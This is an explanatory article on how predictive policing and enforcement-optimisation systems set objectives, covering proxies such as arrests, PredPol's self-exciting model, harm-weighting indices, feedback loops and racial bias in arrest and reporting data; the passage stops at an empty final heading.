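# Specifying objectives for predictive policing and enforcement-optimisation systems

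## How crime records become a recommended action

Predictive policing uses statistical models of past records to recommend where police should patrol, whom they should watch or which cases they should open. Tax authorities, safety inspectorates and immigration agencies use software that works on the same principle, and the term "enforcement optimisation" covers all of these systems. They are appealing because agencies have far fewer officers than places to send them, offences are heavily concentrated in certain streets and businesses, and a ranking computed from last year's records may well be a better guide than habit to where officers should go.

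The *objective* of such a system is the quantity its designers want it to maximise or minimise. A police force's real goal is something like "less crime" or "less harm from crime", but nobody can measure that directly, because a burglary that never happened leaves no record. Designers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, such as arrests in place of crime. How far the proxy departs from the goal depends on a series of decisions, many of them made by people who never use the software, such as victims, desk officers and patrol sergeants.

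### From an event to a patrol

Suppose someone forces the back door of a flat and steals a laptop. Whether this event becomes a record depends first on the tenant, who may call the police or may decide that they will never find the laptop. If she calls, an officer has to classify what happened, and could record it as burglary or as something less serious. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out how much such classification decisions matter. The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of the company PredPol, took a real crime dataset and removed or added between 2% and 20% of the crimes, to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade what they see. He had to remove many crimes before the model's parameters moved by more than one standard deviation, his threshold for a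 noticeable change, but adding 10% was enough.

Next, a developer picks the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as burglary reports, all calls for help, or arrests. The Los Angeles field trial of PredPol's model counted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations. The same code would rank streets differently if the label were drug arrests.

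The model then turns the records into a score for each place, person or case. The developer must also decide how many years of history to use, how large an area each score covers, and how quickly an old incident stops counting.

A system needs an *allocation rule* to turn its predictions into recommended actions. In Los Angeles the rule was to patrol the 20 highest-scoring areas. A force could instead spread its officers in proportion to the scores. The choice matters most when the scores are close, because under a top-20 rule the area in 21st place gets nothing, however narrowly it missed. Semsar and colleagues make this point in criticising a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues, who ran PredPol's model on synthetic crimes scattered at random, sent police to the ten top-ranked regions, and saw clear hotspots after 48 simulated days. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hotspots to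 the model, but the rule may be largely responsible, since ten regions would have received all the police even if the model had scored every region alike.

The recommendation usually specifies which block officers should drive to, but not what they should do there. They decide for themselves whether to talk to shopkeepers, park with the lights on or search teenagers. If they come across an offence, they write it up, and the new record is added to the data used to calculate future scores. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which the system's recommendations shape the data it later learns from.

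### Recorded crime and Goodhart's law

*Recorded crime* means the offences that enter police data, as distinct from all offences committed. A *reported incident* enters the data because a victim or witness told the police, and a *discovered incident* enters because officers were there to observe it. Car theft is mostly reported, partly because insurers ask for a crime number, while drug possession is nearly all discovered. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the rate at which area A generates data as $w_d d_A + w_r r_A$, where $d_A$ is the rate at which visiting officers discover incidents, $r_A$ is the rate at which residents report them, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_r$ add up to 1. The true crime rate does not appear in the expression. Two areas with identical crime will produce different totals if people in one of them distrust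 the police, or if officers visit one of them more.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Recorded burglary is a decent guide to actual burglary when nobody's promotion depends on it. But a district commander with a target of 20% fewer burglaries can reach it by preventing break-ins, by making them tedious to report, or by having her officers record forced doors as criminal damage. All three lower the figure, and an optimiser that uses only the figure cannot distinguish them.

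### Places, people and cases

Systems that rank places divide a city into small cells and score each one for the coming shift or day. They grew out of hot spots policing, in which analysts map past crime with fairly simple statistics and police send officers to the areas where it is concentrated. An advantage of ranking places is that residents keep reporting crimes in areas police do not patrol, so some data arrives regardless of what the system recommended.

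Systems that rank people give each person a score. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police used from the early 2010s until 2019, gave people scores of up to 500 for their risk of involvement in a shooting, as shooter or as victim. A single number does not separate these two very different risks. Wrongly ranking a person may also send officers to their home, whereas wrongly ranking a street leads to some unnecessary patrols.

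Systems that select cases choose among those the agency already has on file. The US Internal Revenue Service has for decades scored tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Food and workplace inspectorates can rank their visits by predicted violations. ELITE, a tool that US immigration officers use to find people to deport, also selects cases. The natural measure for these systems is the *hit rate*, the share of stops, searches or audits that find an offence. But the agency learns the outcome only for cases it opened. People don't report their own tax fraud, so the agency often has no equivalent of burglary reports from which to learn what the system missed.

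The families overlap in practice. A map of places can draw on data about known offenders, and police can use a list of people to send a patrol to a particular street.

### PredPol's model, step by step

PredPol sold the best-known place-ranking system, and its model is simple enough to work through by hand. The idea comes from seismology, where earthquakes happen at a steady background rate and each one temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Burglary behaves a little like this, because a burglar who found an easy house tends to return to it or to its neighbours. Criminologists call this pattern *near-repeats*. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) adds retaliation as a second reason one crime can lead to others nearby. It also explains the background rate by noting that several criminological theories expect the chronic level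 of crime to vary widely from place to place.

The formula that Ensign and colleagues give comes to this, with one term in the brackets for each past incident:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \theta\omega \left( e^{-\omega a_1} + e^{-\omega a_2} + \dots + e^{-\omega a_n} \right)$$

with these symbols:

- $\lambda_r(t)$ is the predicted rate of incidents in region $r$ at time $t$. This is the score.
- $\mu_r$ is the background rate of region $r$, which stays constant.
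- $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ are the ages of the region's $n$ past incidents, meaning how long before $t$ each one happened.
- $\theta$ sets how strongly one incident generates others. Adding up an incident's whole contribution over time gives exactly $\theta$, so $\theta = 0.3$ means that ten incidents set off three more, on average.
- $\omega$ sets how fast the effect fades.

A hypothetical cell has a background rate of 0.05 incidents a day, or one every 20 days, with $\theta = 0.3$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic). The database holds three recent incidents there, from one, three and ten days ago. Each added $\theta\omega = 0.03$ to the rate when it happened, and that contribution halves about every seven days. Yesterday's incident now contributes $0.03 \times e^{-0.1} = 0.027$, the one from three days ago 0.022, and the oldest 0.011, for a total of 0.060.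 Adding the background rate gives a score of 0.110 incidents a day, more than double the background rate alone.

A second cell has a higher background rate, 0.08, and no recent incidents. The first cell outranks it today, but if nothing further happens in either, their scores will be equal after a week, and the second cell will then rank higher. Unlike a fixed hotspot map, the model responds to short bursts of incidents. Its ranking also depends on how incidents come to be recorded. If the first cell's two latest incidents were recorded only because a patrol car was passing, then without that car the cell would have scored 0.061, and the patrol would have gone to the second cell.

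Expectation-maximisation estimates the parameters from the data by alternating between two steps. First, it uses the current parameter estimates to calculate how likely each incident is to be a background event or an aftershock of each earlier incident. For a new incident in the first cell today, the probabilities would be 45% background, 25% aftershock of yesterday's incident, 20% aftershock of the one three days ago and 10% aftershock of the oldest. Second, it re-estimates $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ from those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) reports a test of this kind of model on Los Angeles residential burglaries and describes the model as in many ways superior to a map that spreads each past crime over a fixed distance chosen in advance.

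A fuller version of the model lets other types of offence raise the predicted rate of the one the police are interested in. Each type has its own weight, and its effect spreads to nearby locations. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* notes that the effects of different types could also fade at different speeds, but that this would dramatically increase the number of parameters. The version it describes therefore uses one speed for all types, and this simplification, made for convenience, influences where officers go.

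The formula uses no demographic data and no arrest profiles of individuals. Its only input is reported and discovered incidents. This made it easy to present the product as neutral, but Ensign and colleagues conclude that, because PredPol receives only this data, it predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered rather than where crime will happen.

### Planners that learn from rewards

PredPol's model forecasts, and a separate rule does the allocating. Reinforcement learning merges the two. The software controls simulated patrols, tries out moves, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most. There is no need for a label in the ordinary sense, because the reward does the work of the objective. Semsar and colleagues survey several such planners, with these rewards:

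- One planner earns a reward when a patrol is present where a crime is happening, and a penalty when a crime happens with no patrol there.
- Another aims for as many successful responses to incidents as possible with as little disruption as possible to the patrol schedule.
- A route planner treats the city as a network of roads, each with a length and a crime risk. Patrolling a high-risk road pays well, and returning to the same road pays less.
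- A planner for several patrols at once gains from faster response and better coverage and loses from delays and gaps. One variant also pays for even coverage across the city, as a fairness measure.

None of these objectives is to reduce crime. The planner that rewards presence at a crime gives no reward to a patrol that scares a burglar off before he starts, but rewards one that arrives mid-burglary. The designers presumably did not prefer the second outcome, but they needed something a simulator could count.

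### PredPol from 2011 to 2023

The model came out of academic work with the Los Angeles Police Department. Police in Santa Cruz, California, began using the software in 2011, Los Angeles followed within months, and the researchers formed a company around it. Officers received a daily map with squares about 150 metres on a side. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the model in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. By then, competitors such as HunchLab were selling similar products.

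Opinion turned against PredPol after 2016, when Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated it on drug-crime records from Oakland and found that it would repeatedly send police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Kent stopped using the software in 2018, and Los Angeles did the same in April 2020, citing its budget. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, PredPol's first customer, banned predictive policing. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and acquired some of its patents.

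### What is in use or under construction

In *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025), the UK government asked researchers and companies to build a live map of England and Wales that can "detect, track and predict" crime. It put in an initial £4 million and wants prototypes by April 2026 and a fully operational map by 2030. The data would come from police, councils and social services, and would include criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. The map would therefore rank places using data that is partly about people. *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from UKRI, the research funder that runs the programme, also lists analysis of offender networks among the work of the first four projects.

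The map has since moved to a second phase. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) announced in April that this phase would build the AI-powered national map at street level, covering knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour. In late July, UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* page still gave 2030 as the delivery date. Local pilots that use the map are supposed to achieve a 30% reduction in "crime metrics" for the offences they target. Goodhart's law applies to this target, since the metrics could fall without a matching fall in crime.

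Police already work from a simpler map. *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the UK government's plan to halve knife crime, describes a Home Office tool that divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres and plots every recorded knife offence. All the knife crime recorded between 2024 and 2025 fell in less than 2.5% of the hexagons, but the share would be small even if the offences were spread out, because there are far fewer offences than hexagons. The Home Office's *More than 80,000 knives taken off the streets* (2026) equates an 11% fall in knife crime with almost 6,000 offences, which implies roughly 50,000 offences a year. Those could fall in at most 3 or 4% of the hexagons, even if no two shared one. The government also warns that nobody has checked the location data with individual forces. Still, some hexagons clearly do contain many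 offences, and £26.25 million is going to such hotspots this year across 27 police force areas, with more than 230 hotspots on the list by November 2026.

People decide how to respond to a hotspot. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (2026) promised more patrols, new CCTV, live facial recognition and knife arches, which are walk-through metal detectors. In Brixton, where the tool picked out two hexagons, police and the council found that phone robberies were behind most of the trouble, and their response included youth outreach and redesigning the spots where people hid knives. Unlike redesigning those spots, using an arch produces discovered incidents. Knives found at an arch can make the hexagon look worse the next year only if the analysts count possession alongside robberies and stabbings.

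PoliceAI, the national centre that opened on 10 June 2026, works mostly on tasks other than prediction. In its first year it is to sift digital evidence in up to ten forces, counter deepfakes and trace stolen goods. Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* had announced a £115 million centre for April, but the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026) puts its funding at £75 million over three years. Two of its plans matter most for predictive systems: a public register of the AI tools that police use, with a first version promised for autumn 2026, and independent testing of models for accuracy and bias.

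American use is scattered across individual departments and agencies. Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues complain that nobody first analysed how the tools might behave there over the long run. *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, reports that the University of South Florida and the Sarasota police started a pilot in February 2026 that forecasts crime patterns to help place patrols in real time. The same article relays WIRED's findings about Flock Safety, whose camera network covers more than 6,000 communities. Flock's new investigation software lets an officer ask in ordinary language for the people whose cars appeared most often in an area over a given period, which amounts to ranking people, though it is not marketed as a forecast.

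404 Media reported in September 2026, in a story quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, that secretive US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers whom they don't suspect of a specific crime but whom the government thinks are worth searching. If a search uncovers an offence, it is recorded, but there is no record of whether drivers with the same spending habits who weren't stopped had also committed one.

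## Deciding what counts as success

Software cannot optimise for "preventing crime", which police chiefs and ministers often promise, because the phrase doesn't specify which crimes count, how much weight each one gets, what area and period are covered, or what the police may subject people to in the process. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide to discrimination for data scientists, gives making neighbourhoods safe as an example of a goal too vague for a predictive model. It suggests instead something like reducing violent crime without hiring more officers, which at least specifies the type of crime and the resources available.

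### Four goals and four patrols

Suppose a force has one spare team for a month and four places to send it, with these (invented) results:

| Where the team goes | Offences prevented | Victims spared | Offenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail park | 40 shop thefts | 4 shops | 3 |
| Station underpass | 3 robberies | 3 people | 1 |
| Residential streets | 15 bicycle thefts | 15 people | 0 |
| Nightlife district, searching for drugs | 0 | 0 | 25 |

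With the same forecasts, the best place to send the team depends on the force's goal. A force that wants fewer offences should choose the retail park. If it wants less harm, it should choose the underpass, since most people would accept 40 shop thefts to avoid three robberies. If it wants fewer victims, it should choose the residential streets, because the retail park's thefts affect the same four shops. The team would find by far the most offenders in the nightlife district, but it would prevent no offences there.

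Police officers can use traffic stops to look for drugs and weapons or to make roads safer, and the two aims lead them to stop different drivers. *Re-prioritizing traffic stops to reduce motor vehicle crash outcomes and racial disparities* concludes that shifting stops towards road safety can reduce crash harm and racial disparities, and may not worsen crime.

### A general objective

Most of what people want from enforcement fits one expression, harm-weighted offences prevented minus enforcement burden:

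$$J(a) = \sum_k w_k \left(N_k^{0} - N_k^{a}\right) - B(a)$$

- $a$ is a plan, such as a month's patrol schedule, and $J(a)$ is its value.
- $k$ stands for a type of offence, and the sum runs over all types.
- $N_k^{0}$ is the number of offences of type $k$ that would happen without the plan, and $N_k^{a}$ is the number that happen with it. The difference is the number prevented.
- $w_k$ is the *harm weight*, a number saying how much one offence of type $k$ counts relative to others.
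- $B(a)$ is the *enforcement burden*, the harm enforcement does to the people it touches, including those who did nothing wrong. It has to be in the same unit as the weights.

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of optimal punishment weighs much the same things.

The number of offences a plan prevents is a fact, although analysts have to estimate it because nobody can observe $N_k^{0}$. The weights and the burden are value judgements, which analysts and software vendors have no special authority to make. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud (2016), in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, argue that weights should come from a process that a democratic government has adopted. Police officers in Britain, Australia and Latin America had told them they couldn't use a harm index openly until their government approved it. Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, reports that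 in England and Wales an elected Police and Crime Commissioner in each force had by then taken over most priority-setting from national government, so commissioners would be a natural choice to approve the weights.

It's less clear who should set $B$. The British harm indices assign a value to a stolen bicycle but not to a fruitless search. If nobody sets a value, the burden defaults to zero, and a plan that searches 1,000 people to find ten knives scores the same as one that searches 50 people to find ten. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. They could have recovered almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people if they had frisked only those with a high probability of carrying one. Any positive value for the burden of a frisk would favour the narrower policy.

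### How harm weights are made

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index measures harm in days of imprisonment. For each offence, Sherman and colleagues take the lowest starting point in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, which is the sentence for a first offender before the judge considers anything that makes the case better or worse. The 15-year starting point for murder gives a weight of 5,475, and robbery gets 365. Where the starting point is a fine, they use the time it would take to earn that amount at the minimum wage, which gives shop theft a weight of 2.

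The smallest weights are partly a matter of convention. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that if the fine calculation had been updated for today's wages, the largest fines would have scored about the same as community orders, which are a more serious penalty. The index therefore kept its old scores of 1, 2 and 3 for fines. Its February 2026 update uses weights from similar offences where no guideline exists yet, as with crimes under the Online Safety Act.

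The index leaves out discovered incidents, as well as thefts that store detectives catch. Otherwise a force that made more drug arrests would appear to have more harm on its streets. On this measure, harm fell by about a fifth between 2002/03 and 2011/12, while the number of offences fell by 37%. Thefts and criminal damage dropped sharply, but recorded rapes rose.

The Crime Severity Score, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), uses the sentences that courts actually pass. ONS (2016) multiplies the share of offenders who receive each type of punishment by its average length in days, after converting fines and community orders into equivalent days in prison. Of the people sentenced for shoplifting between 2011 and 2015, 19% went to prison for an average of 56 days, 24% got community orders equivalent to 8 days, and 17% got fines equivalent to about one day:

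$$0.19 \times 56 + 0.24 \times 8 + 0.17 \times 0.96 \approx 13$$

ONS considered using the guidelines instead, but found that they had too many gaps to cover its detailed offence categories. It updated the weights in 2021 and still publishes the score, most recently in *Crime Severity Score* (2025).

### How the choice of weights changes the ranking

Ashby lists the two sets of weights side by side. A bicycle theft scores 2 on the Cambridge index and 16 on the Severity Score, a robbery 365 and 746, and a home burglary 19 and 438. Applied to three invented areas, they give:

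| Area | Offences in a month | Count | Cambridge index | Severity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 120 bicycle thefts | **120** | 240 | 1,920 |
| Riverside | 4 robberies | 4 | **1,460** | 2,984 |
| Hillcrest | 10 home burglaries | 10 | 190 | **4,380** |

Northgate has 30 times as many offences as Riverside, but Riverside scores higher on both the Cambridge index and the Severity Score. A force with one patrol would send it to Northgate if it ranked areas by number of offences, to Riverside if it used the Cambridge index, and to Hillcrest if it used the Severity Score.

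Real data show similar reversals. Ashby found that home burglary made up 2% of all harm in England and Wales on the Cambridge index and 16% on the Severity Score. The West Midlands had the third-highest harm per resident of any force area on one index and the 17th-highest on the other. If the government distributed a quarter of its police grant by harm, the choice of index would change annual funding by more than £1 million for 33 of the 43 forces. Ashby saw no reason to prefer either index. A force could at least calculate both and look closely at any area whose rank differs between them.

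### Objections to sentence-based weights

Besides harm, sentences reflect how blameworthy the offender was, whether they have a record and whether they pleaded guilty. Sherman and colleagues avoid much of this by using starting points, but Ashby notes that these also miss aggravating features that nearly always accompany an offence. Distraction burglars, for example, almost always target vulnerable people. Starting points also depend on how analysts group offences. Sherman and colleagues gave sexual assault a weight of 365. Ashby, who took the lower starting point wherever a category mixed offences of different seriousness, lists it at 19 for victims aged 13 and over, the same as burgling a home.

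Lewis et al. (2024) raise a more worrying problem with basing weights on actual sentences. They cite research on drug offences in which the odds of prison for minority ethnic offenders were more than twice those for white offenders. Harsher sentences raise the weight for drug crime, a higher weight draws police to places where minority groups live, and the police then find more drugs there. Lewis et al. note that the Severity Score's weight for drug trafficking rose from 513 to 667 when ONS updated it. The rise is consistent with their argument, but courts may simply have become tougher on all traffickers. The paper also doesn't trace the effect to any actual patrols.

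Leaving discovered incidents out of the index would remove most drug offences, but unequal sentences could still distort the weights of other crimes. Lewis et al. found no evidence of the same problem in the guidelines' starting points, which seems a good reason to prefer the Cambridge weights for directing patrols. Lewis et al. don't want police to abandon weighting, partly because surveys show that minority ethnic groups suffer the most crime and so could gain most from well-targeted prevention.

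Weights that follow sentences also risk circularity. If sentences lengthen every year, the weights will make crime appear to get worse even when only the punishments have changed. The Sentencing Academy's *Technical Appendix Plotting Sentence Severity and Crime Seriousness* (2026) avoids this by fixing its weights at 2011–2015 sentences. ONS planned to update its weights every five years and apply the new set to the whole series, which would also prevent a false trend.

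Analysts could instead set the weights by asking the public how serious each crime is. Sherman and colleagues object that surveys of crime victims cannot cover homicide, and that any new data collection costs money. In a well-known American survey, respondents rated the worst crime about 360 times as serious as the most minor, whereas the Cambridge weights run from 1 to 5,475. An index built on those ratings would therefore give petty crime considerably more influence than the Cambridge index does.

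### What a count leaves out

If a patrol pushes a burglar two streets away, the offence count for the patrolled street falls even though the patrol has prevented nothing. The systematic review *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* finds that this displacement is rare and that nearby areas more often benefit, although it acknowledges that Blattman and colleagues argue otherwise. The objective should therefore also count offences in the surrounding streets, to capture either effect.

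The period over which success is measured matters as much as the area. An arrest for drug possession may make this month's figures look better and leave the person without a job next year, which could lead to more offending. A system that scores each shift separately will not count those later harms.

Weights also don't account for offences that never enter the data, since an unrecorded offence adds nothing to the index whatever its weight. Ashby suggests adjusting both indices for reporting rates, so that if victims report one robbery in three, each recorded robbery would count three times. Repeated abuse is hard to capture even when victims report it, because an index adds up the incidents separately, and Lewis et al. note that the harm of partner abuse may exceed the total harm of the individual incidents.

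Better recording can look like rising harm. Suffolk's offence rate fell by 17% between 2002/03 and 2015/16, while its Severity Score rose by 12%. Crime there may have become more serious, but better recording could also have raised the score. In 2014 inspectors estimated that forces across England and Wales had failed to record 19% of the offences they should have, and the improvements that followed focused on violent and sexual offences, which the score weights heavily.

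### Benefits and burdens in 242 US cities

Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimated what happens to both crime and arrests when a city hires more officers. They used data from 242 large US cities between 1981 and 2018. Simply comparing cities could mislead, because cities may hire officers in response to crime and because the records of police numbers contain errors. Chalfin and colleagues corrected for the errors with a second, separately collected count of officers. In another analysis, covering 1990 to 2018, they relied on hiring that followed from federal grants, whose timing was plausibly unrelated to local crime trends. The two methods gave these ranges:

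| Outcome | Yearly change per additional officer |
|---|---|
| Homicides | 0.06 to 0.1 fewer |
| Serious crimes (the FBI's "index crimes") | 18 to 24 fewer |
| Arrests for serious crimes | 1.0 to 1.6 fewer |
| Arrests for low-level offences | 7 to 22 more |

Per capita, homicides fell about twice as much for Black residents as for white residents, and arrests for serious crimes fell four to six times as much. Low-level arrests also appeared to rise more for Black residents, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. It was significant for liquor violations and drug possession, where arrests rose 2.5 to 3 times as much.

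The general objective can be applied to these figures, which imply roughly 120 to 210 extra low-level arrests for each homicide prevented. If a homicide counts for 5,475 days, as on the Cambridge index, the arrests would cancel that benefit only if each did as much harm as 26 to 45 days in prison. Including the other serious crimes prevented raises that threshold. Many people would put the harm of a night in a cell well below it, though an arrest that makes someone lose their job might come close. Whatever the result, a single total doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed, so a city would need to report $B$ separately for each group.

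The city might also be able to keep most of the benefit of a larger force while making far fewer low-level arrests. Arrests for serious crimes fell as forces grew, which suggests that officers prevent crime mainly by deterring it. Chalfin and colleagues cite research in which intensive low-level enforcement had only a modest effect on major crime.

### Common offences in place of rare ones

Harm weights give most of the influence to serious offences, which are rare. On the Home Office's knife crime map, the average hexagon has about one offence every 30 years, so a model that has to predict stabbings by hexagon and shift has almost no examples to learn from.

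d'Alessandro and colleagues describe the temptation this creates. A developer can add common minor offences, such as loitering and drug possession, to the label, or predict them alone as a proxy for violence. The model then seems to predict better, but mostly because it is predicting something else. With 50 robberies and 2,000 nuisance offences in the data, nuisance makes up 98% of the examples and largely determines what the model learns. These offences are concentrated in poorer and minority neighbourhoods, and most are discovered incidents, so they bring in the same problem as using arrests as a label. The substitution makes sense only if nuisance offences are a good guide to where violence will happen, and d'Alessandro and colleagues consider the evidence for that weak.

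Their remedy is to weight errors on serious crimes more heavily during training. With a weight of 365 for each robbery and 2 for each nuisance offence, robberies would account for 82% of the total weight. This corrects the balance between the offences, but the model still has only 50 robberies to learn from and may overfit to where they happened to occur.

Another option, suggested by the fuller version of PredPol's model, is to use minor offences as predictors while keeping robbery as the label. Fitting the model then shows how much loitering reports help predict robbery, which may be very little. Developers can also forecast robbery over larger areas and longer periods, such as a whole district for a month, although officers would then get a less precise map.

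## Choosing the outcome the model predicts

A police force that has decided to focus on robbery must still choose which record of robbery the model should predict. One mugging can appear in the emergency call log, the crime database, the arrest file, the court register and a hospital's admissions records, and each of these omits different cases. If the chosen record misses many offences against a group, the system gives that group less protection. A group also gets more enforcement than others who behave the same way if the record captures an unusually large share of the offences it commits.

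| Label | What it misses | Whom the gap affects |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Offences that police never hear about or never solve | Groups that police watch closely, who look more criminal than they are, and victims in places where police solve few cases |
| Incidents reported by the public | Offences that victims keep to themselves or officers decline to record, and most drug offences | Victims who distrust the police or whom officers don't believe |
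| Emergency calls | Offences nobody phones about | Victims who avoid calling, and people whom callers wrongly suspect |
| Convictions | Everything arrests miss, plus cases that collapse | Victims of offences that are hard to prove, such as rape |
| Victim surveys | Murder, drug offences and most crime against businesses | Prisoners and homeless people, whom surveys rarely reach |
| Hospital and ambulance records | Threats, and robberies without injury | Injured people who stay away from hospitals |
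| Shooting victimisation | All violence without a gunshot wound | Victims of stabbings and domestic abuse |

### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

Systems that score people usually rely on arrests, because a burglary report rarely names the burglar. But some people are more likely than others to be arrested for the same offence, and which people are more likely to be arrested depends on the offence.

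Black marijuana users are more likely than white users to face police enforcement. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) calculated an enforcement rate for each racial group in each county by dividing the incidents that police recorded by the number of days on which residents used the drug, estimated from a national survey. In 1,494 of 2,083 counties, the rate for Black residents was more than twice the rate for white residents.

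Part of the gap comes from where people buy marijuana. Among male users aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35% of Black men bought in public places, against 20% of white men. When Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, only 574 counties still had a ratio above two. A marijuana arrest therefore partly measures how visible the user was. Buying habits can't explain the results for drink-driving, though, where the rate for Black drivers was more than double the rate for white drivers in 73% of the counties with data. PredPol suggested in its guidance that customers should not use its software to predict drug crimes and other offences without clear victims, but there is evidence that some did.

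Many researchers regard arrests for violence as a safer label than drug arrests, because officers have less discretion over violent offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

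Much of this gap comes from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Black people were 89% of the offenders in Memphis and 57% in the Nashville area. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders happened in Memphis, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

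Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either way, a model trained on assault arrests would rate Memphis as safer than it is. Most of the people who lost protection as a result would be Black, because most of this violence is between people of the same race.

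A developer therefore can't fix arrest data with a single correction for race. They would have to reduce the count of Black people's drug arrests and increase the count of their assault arrests, by amounts that differ between cities.

These arrest rates also cover only offences that police knew about. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) adds an estimate of unreported offences and finds that about one in twenty sex offences and one in five simple assaults lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests would badly underestimate how often sex offenders reoffend.

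### What unrecorded offences do to risk scores

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much the arrest label distorts four tools that score people's risk of reoffending. Their method starts from a simple relation, in which $N$ is the number of offences a group commits, $A$ its number of arrests and $R$ the share of its offences that lead to arrest:

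$$N = \frac{A}{R}$$

Suppose police make an arrest for 1 in 20 drug offences committed by one group and 1 in 10 committed by another. Ten arrests then represent 200 offences in the first group and 100 in the second, but a tool that counts arrests treats the two groups alike.

Zilka and colleagues took values of $R$ for each race, sex and age group from national surveys and used them to add simulated offences to the real arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas. The tools scored Black people 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people with similar arrest records, and 4.5 to 11 points higher than white people with similar estimated offending, where a point is 1% of the tool's range. On the score for any new arrest, the racial gap widened by about 8 points among men aged 18 to 29, but by only about 2 among women of the same age.

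The exact figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, especially about how to distribute a group's unrecorded offences among its members. The gap between Black and white people persisted when the researchers varied these assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. National arrest rates may also be a poor guide to one Texas county.

Predicting convictions instead of arrests would exclude some arrests of innocent people. But a conviction normally needs a suspect whom police have identified, so conviction data has most of the same gaps as arrest data, and Zilka and colleagues expect racial disparities in the step from arrest to conviction as well. Convictions also arrive months or years late, so they are nearly useless for deciding where to patrol tonight.

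### Reports and calls from the public

A crime report doesn't require police to find a suspect, so it avoids many of these problems. But it still depends on victims calling and officers recording what they hear. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites Kensington as an example. Middle-class residents there tend to report crimes and have their complaints accepted. Police tend to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities are less willing to complain.

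Using emergency calls avoids the part of this problem that officers cause, because each call is logged before an officer decides what happened. In Kensington, using calls as the label would restore many of the complaints that police rejected, but not the incidents that residents never reported. A force could also compare its call log with its crime database by district to see where officers reject the most complaints.

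However, callers make mistakes, and some are prejudiced. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) lists three possible sources of a racial disparity that follows from emergency calls: how accurate the callers are, how police treat offenders, and how police treat innocent people. An analyst can isolate one of these only by making assumptions about the other two.

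Unequal reporting by victims can skew a model's predictions even when police behaviour has no influence on the data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) showed this with a simulation of Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They generated synthetic crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some to match how often victims there report crimes. They gave the remaining reports to two models, one of the same family as PredPol's and one that averages recent counts. According to Semsar and colleagues, both models predicted fewer hotspots in districts with low reporting, regardless of how much crime there really was.

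Suppose one district has 100 robberies a month and victims report 15% of them, while another has 60 and victims report 35%. The model receives 15 reports from the first district and 21 from the second, so the safer district gets the patrol. A more sophisticated model won't help, because nothing in the reports distinguishes a district with few robberies from one where few victims report them.

### How much misrecording does it take?

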